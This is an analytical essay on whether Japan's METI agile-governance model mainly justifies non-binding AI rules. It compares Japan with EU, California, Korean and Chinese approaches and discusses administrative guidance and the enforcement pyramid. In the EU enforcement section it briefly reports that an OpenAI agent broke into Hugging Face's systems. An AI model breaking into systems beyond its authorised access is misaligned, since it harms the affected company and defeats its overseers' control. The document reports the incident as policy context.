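Under METI's design, companies choose their own methods, and in return they accept a goal set in statute, explain how they meet it and face penalties if they miss it. Critics of agile governance argue that governments give companies this freedom without the obligations, then use METI's vocabulary to present the result as modern regulation.

The charge that the model mainly justifies non-binding rules describes some of the policies governments have adopted much better than others. Operators of gas plants and digital platforms in Japan have legal duties, and officials can act against them. AI developers had guidelines but no binding goal specific to AI, and the G7 ministers acknowledged the need for agile governance but left out liability. The charge also implies that the model helped cause the reliance on non-binding rules by giving officials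 a respectable reason not to legislate. That is harder to show, because a government that prefers voluntary rules can choose them without METI's help.

### A warning from inside METI

According to METI's minutes, Chizuru Suga, the METI director in charge of the project, warned at the start of the Study Group's 14th meeting on 1 September 2021 that agile governance could easily lead to the mass production of unenforceable guidelines. Suga asked the members to discuss how to avoid this by connecting the model to regulatory reform, auditing and corporate governance.

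Several members had similar worries. One supported soft law but wanted binding law to cover its weaknesses, with certification to check what companies were doing and sanctions to encourage compliance. Another, speaking about consumer law, wanted independent committees to help write self-regulation so that officials and trade associations would not decide everything themselves. There was also a proposal for a "governance reform promotion act". Suga replied that METI would not hesitate to pursue a law if the group concluded that one was necessary.

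The work plan for that year, however, leaned toward non-binding rules. One of the four missions Hiroki Habuka presented was to create tools for introducing agile governance, such as guidelines and standards. None of the missions was to draft a bill, although the group's wider list of actions included reforming regulation.

Over the next five years, METI and the communications ministry published four more versions of their AI guidelines, and the AI promotion act of 2025 set no standard for how safe an AI model must be. Suga's warning was therefore accurate for AI. But the minutes are also evidence against the harshest version of the charge, that the model was meant as a cover for voluntary rules, because people with that aim would have had little reason to raise the problem themselves and publish the discussion.

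### A ministry that promotes industry

METI's founding law tasks it with developing the economy and industry, largely by making private business more vigorous. A member at the September 2021 meeting described the project as applying agile governance to promote industry. METI therefore has an obvious reason to prefer rules that companies do not object to.

This doesn't prove that METI acted on that preference. The same ministry proposed strict liability, which many companies would strongly dislike. METI's limited authority explains the pattern at least as well. METI can publish a guideline on its own, but it needs the cabinet and the Diet for a statute, and criminal law and the general law of liability belong to the Ministry of Justice. It could therefore deliver only the flexible half of the model by itself. The result for the public is the same under either explanation, but the remedy is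 different. If the obstacle was METI's limited authority, the project needed a sponsor with more power over legislation, such as the Cabinet Office, which is now preparing the binding duties for AI.

Academic research gives the charge some support. In *Japan's Developing Agile Governance*, a paper accepted for a conference in August 2026, Oberlaender of Halle University in Germany analysed the text of four METI reports published between 2019 and 2025. He found that they draw on international ideas about trustworthy AI but adapt them to favour flexible rules, policy experiments and industrial competitiveness. He argues that the reports helped to legitimise an incremental approach to regulation and to embed the 2025 act in the government's plans for Society 5.0.

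However, an incremental approach can still be binding, since a government can introduce binding duties one at a time. A study of METI's reports is also good evidence that they supplied a justification, but much weaker evidence that anyone needed it, because it cannot show what ministers would have done without them.

### Non-binding rules in other countries

Comparing Japan with governments that never adopted agile governance is one way to judge whether it made a difference. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared places that have no frontier developer of their own, including Japan, Britain, India, South Korea and the European Union. They searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) and recorded each provision on assessing large-scale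 risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or reporting serious incidents. The search ended on 30 July 2026, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

| | Provisions found | Of which binding |
|---|---|---|
| **All twenty jurisdictions** | 382 | 85 |
| **United Kingdom** | 44 | 12 |
| **Japan** | 25 | 0 |
| **India** | 20 | 1 |
| **South Korea** | 16 | 8 |

Japan had more provisions than South Korea but none in binding law, which fits the charge that its model mainly justifies non-binding rules. But half of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision in force either, and none of Britain's 12 places a duty on the company that provides a general-purpose model. Singapore and India publish methods for testing AI without requiring developers to use them. Voluntary rules are therefore a common choice for governments whose AI comes mostly from abroad, and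 Japan might well have started with them even if METI had never written about agile governance.

South Korea is an awkward comparison for Japan because it also has a large technology industry to protect, yet it passed a law with duties for AI companies and a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. Japan could have done something similar.

Schwab and colleagues built the categories behind these figures partly from European law, so the European Union was likely to look complete. They left out national security and most law that was not written with general-purpose AI in mind. Their counts of provisions also don't measure how strict a government is. The paper is a working draft and has at least one inconsistency. Its abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the European Union requires a model's developer to evaluate it, but the findings list a Korean provision that does.

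### When guidance means "obey"

The same study contains the best-known defence of Japan's approach, that non-binding rules bind in practice. Schwab and colleagues report that companies and other recipients of a Japanese ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". Their evidence is an interview with one anonymous expert, the only interviewee they refer to for Japan. They held interviews about only three countries, did not observe whether companies follow guidance, and say their method could not have detected the effect without the interview.

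The claim is still plausible, because Japan has a long tradition of *administrative guidance* (*gyōsei shidō*), in which officials ask companies to do things the law does not require. In 1965, METI's predecessor asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry, which controlled coking coal imports under a different law, then threatened to limit Sumitomo's imports, and the company gave in. Companies complied with requests because they knew the ministry could use its other powers against them.

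Japan later restricted this practice through the Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, which says that following guidance is voluntary and forbids officials from penalising anyone who declines. But guidance can still be linked to other powers. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a man challenge a prefecture's recommendation that he abandon his plan for a hospital. The recommendation was not formally binding, but ignoring it would almost certainly have kept the hospital out of the public health insurance system, without which few hospitals can survive.

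These cases suggest that the defence extends only partly to AI. Administrative guidance in the legal sense is a request to a particular person or company. The AI Guidelines for Business are a long document addressed to everyone, and the ministries behind them do not license AI developers or control their supplies. The guidelines are therefore much easier to ignore than a telephone call from an official about one product. The communications ministry's 2025 survey also found low company-wide use of the guidelines, which fits poorly with the claim that companies "obey".

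Government purchasing is a firmer source of pressure. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline under which ministries that buy generative AI use check sheets to test whether a supplier meets their requirements. The ministries verify the system before release and again after a major change to the model. A supplier that wants the contract has to comply, even without a new statute. The interviewee gave a similar example of guidance that means "obey", in which officials screened telecommunications suppliers on national-security grounds without naming the company they had in mind, and everyone understood what they meant.

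Purchasing requirements have a narrower reach than law because they apply only to what the government buys. A developer could offer ministries a carefully tested system and sell a riskier one to everyone else. A developer that does not want government contracts can ignore the requirements.

Informal pressure also has a drawback when it works. In the September 2021 minutes, a Study Group member recalled the standard contracts for Japanese investment partnerships, which the industry used to revise whenever a dispute exposed a problem. After the ministry helped organise the field, newcomers could enter more easily, but departing from the standard began to look suspicious and the contracts became very difficult to change. Guidance that everyone obeys can become as rigid as the old statutes, without a vote in the Diet or a clear route to appeal. Such obedience would answer the objection that guidelines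 are weak, but it would also raise doubts about whether they are agile.

### Foreign companies and copied texts

Guidance probably influences a foreign developer more when the developer depends more on the Japanese government. A company with an office in Tokyo, public contracts and plans for a data centre has several reasons to stay on good terms with ministries. A Chinese developer that publishes a model for anyone to download may have none. Companies that sell through Japanese partners fall between these extremes. In their case, the pressure may reach only the partner, even though the developer controls how the model works.

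Non-binding guidance also influences companies outside Japan. An expert on Chile told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on commercial websites there began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it, although industry resisted at first. In the United Arab Emirates, banks treat the central bank's AI guidance as binding because ignoring it could endanger their licences. Across the twenty jurisdictions, the guidance that companies were under most pressure to follow often came from financial regulators, which already supervise them.

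A country that copies Japan's guidelines therefore does not copy the relationships that may give them force. The guidelines may work well if the country's banking regulator issues them to banks, but they will probably have little effect if a new AI office with no other powers publishes them for foreign developers. This makes the charge more serious abroad than in Japan, since a foreign government can announce that it has adopted a respected Japanese approach while changing almost nothing.

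### A code with a law behind it

The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI show that a government can keep binding rules up to date and enforce flexible ones, which METI's reports sometimes make seem impossible. The EU's rules also resemble METI's 2020 design more closely than Japan's own AI policy has.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can do this. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta publicly declined to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in another way that they comply.

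The code has limited legal weight. As Schwab and colleagues explain, a provider can cite it as evidence of compliance, but only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and nobody has yet finished one for these models. A 2026 amendment also removed the European Commission's power to extend a code to companies that had not signed it. The binding force comes from the duty in the act and the officials who enforce it.

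Officials can add detail without amending the act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) covers a single commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. It distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It also offers a checklist for dividing them. METI wanted guidelines to give companies this kind of detail about how to apply a statute.

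Companies had a year to adjust, because their duties began on 2 August 2025 but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with companies as the first choice even after that date. If discussion is not enough, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market.

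The office quickly began to use these powers, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than thirty providers and that the questions about copyright and transparency were aimed especially at companies that had skipped the voluntary discussions. TIC's en la Web is a small technology blog, so these details need caution, but if they are right, the office treated companies that skipped the discussions differently from those that took part.

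The Commission also publicly threatened AI providers with model recalls. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A European association of small technology firms complained that Europe had responded with "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

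It is too early to say whether any of this made models safer. According to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, and they have to deal with some of the world's richest companies. Governments can also weaken binding rules after passing them. The EU postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

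### Binding a developer to its own promises

California's approach leaves even more to the company. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with large revenues. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, as well as reports about its models, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year and give reasons for any important change. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Schwab and colleagues listed it as binding law that August.

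The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This is close to "comply and explain" with a penalty, because the developer chooses its methods and can revise them but is legally required to follow the framework it publishes.

The weakness of California's act is that it binds developers to explanations they write themselves, without saying how low the risk must be. A cautious developer that makes ambitious commitments therefore has more to violate than one that promises little. METI's design would address this by having the statute set a minimum goal.

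### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose making the checking a competitive business. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to such a scheme. They share METI's view that governments are too slow to write technical rules for AI, but they object to leaving the details to industry bodies because many of those details involve political choices. They argue that engineers can reasonably decide how to stop a boiler exploding, but that people who answer to the public should decide what counts as unfair discrimination.

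Under their proposal, the government sets the result it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government audits their results. A regulator that performs badly can lose its licence.

One of their examples is the danger that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company would have to convince a group of experts that its tests justify high confidence that a model can resist the best available attacks. The experts would begin with this general principle and make it more specific as they learned. The tests could change every month while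 the duty to undergo them stayed binding.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to prevent it. For this to work, officials must have enough expertise to recognise poor work, and there must be enough competing regulators that officials can realistically close one. Biological attacks are too rare to provide results to audit, so the experts would have to judge the quality of the tests instead.

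Unlike METI's loosely defined audits, this scheme makes the purchase compulsory and gives the auditor something to lose. The revised version of the article, published in Jurimetrics in 2026, still presents the scheme as a proposal to add to existing regulation, and not as one expected to suit every use of AI.

They also describe China's quicker and much more centralised route. After China introduced rules for generative AI in 2023, a standards committee turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. Some of the forbidden subjects are political, so this is not an example for a democracy to follow. But it shows that a government can write precise tests for AI soon after a new kind of product appears. METI describes detailed rules as so slow that this sounds almost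 impossible.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *enforcement pyramid* explains why a company would cooperate voluntarily with any of these schemes. At the wide base, where most cases end, the regulator persuades and advises. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then a fine, then criminal charges, and at the narrow top it suspends or revokes the company's licence. If the company begins to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

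Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators should start with persuasion because it is cheaper than punishment and because punishing a well-meaning company can destroy its goodwill. But persuasion works better when companies know that penalties will follow if it fails. A company that would otherwise refuse then has a reason to cooperate early, and a willing company can trust that its competitors will not gain by refusing. The penalties at the top of the pyramid can have this effect even if officials hardly ever use them.

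Whether a developer adopts a safety measure can depend heavily on the size of the threat. Suppose a developer has worldwide sales of €10 billion and the measure would cost it €15 million. Conscience and reputation aside, it will pay for the measure only if it expects refusal to cost more.

| | Maximum fine for this developer | Chance of that fine needed to make refusal a bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | €300 million | More than 5 per cent |
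| **California** | $1 million for each violation | One violation is never enough |
| **Japan's proposal of November 2026** | 100 million yen, or less than €1 million | Even certainty is not enough |

The European fine can therefore work even if officials rarely impose it, as long as developers believe the chance of being fined is above one in twenty. That belief depends partly on whether 36 people can build a case. Japan plans several levels of enforcement, but even the strongest sanction is mild. In Japan, as in California, the pressure would have to come from something other than the fine, such as bad publicity or lawsuits.

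A pyramid can also be too steep if the regulator has nothing between a polite letter and a product ban, because companies may not believe it will use the ban. Japan's earlier AI policy, by contrast, had extensive guidance but almost nothing stronger than the possibility of publicly naming a company.

The theory suits frontier AI less well in one respect. It assumes that the regulator and the company will deal with each other many times, so officials can respond to bad behaviour by being tougher the next time. If the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, officials should start with stronger measures, such as requiring tests before release, and use persuasion for the details.

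### How to recognise a first stage

Supporters of agile governance can describe any set of voluntary guidelines as a first step toward binding rules. That is sometimes true, and starting with guidelines is a sensible way to regulate something that officials do not yet understand. But a government can repeat this claim for twenty years without adopting binding rules. Better evidence of its intent would be commitments that are awkward to abandon and actions it would take only if it planned to go further.

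| Evidence of a first stage | EU rules for general-purpose AI | Japan's AI policy in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **A date or event that makes the rules stricter** | A date in the act, which officials kept | A request by Diet committees to consider binding rules if new dangers appeared, without a definition of such dangers |
| **Checks on whether companies follow the voluntary rules** | Technical discussions with each provider | Small surveys that mostly ask about awareness and use |
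| **Legal power to go further** | Yes, since August 2026 | Only in a proposed bill |
| **Tougher treatment of companies that refuse** | Early signs, from a weak source | Not possible without penalties |

Until November 2026, Japan's AI policy looked much more like an excuse to avoid binding rules than a first stage towards them. The proposal for binding duties is the best evidence that it was a first stage, along with the earlier move to prohibitions for app stores. But both followed events abroad, and a government working through planned stages would depend less on such prompts.

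The G7's Hiroshima code does worse on the same tests, because nobody verifies the reports and no government has said what would make the code binding. It may be a useful source of information, but there is little reason to call it a step toward binding rules.

Passing the bill would not settle whether Japan's model mainly justifies non-binding rules. The government could set the capability level so high that the duties cover almost no one, or leave the responsible ministry without the staff to examine a frontier model. The best evidence will come the first time a developer with a popular product gives an inadequate answer and officials have to decide whether to send another request or issue an order.
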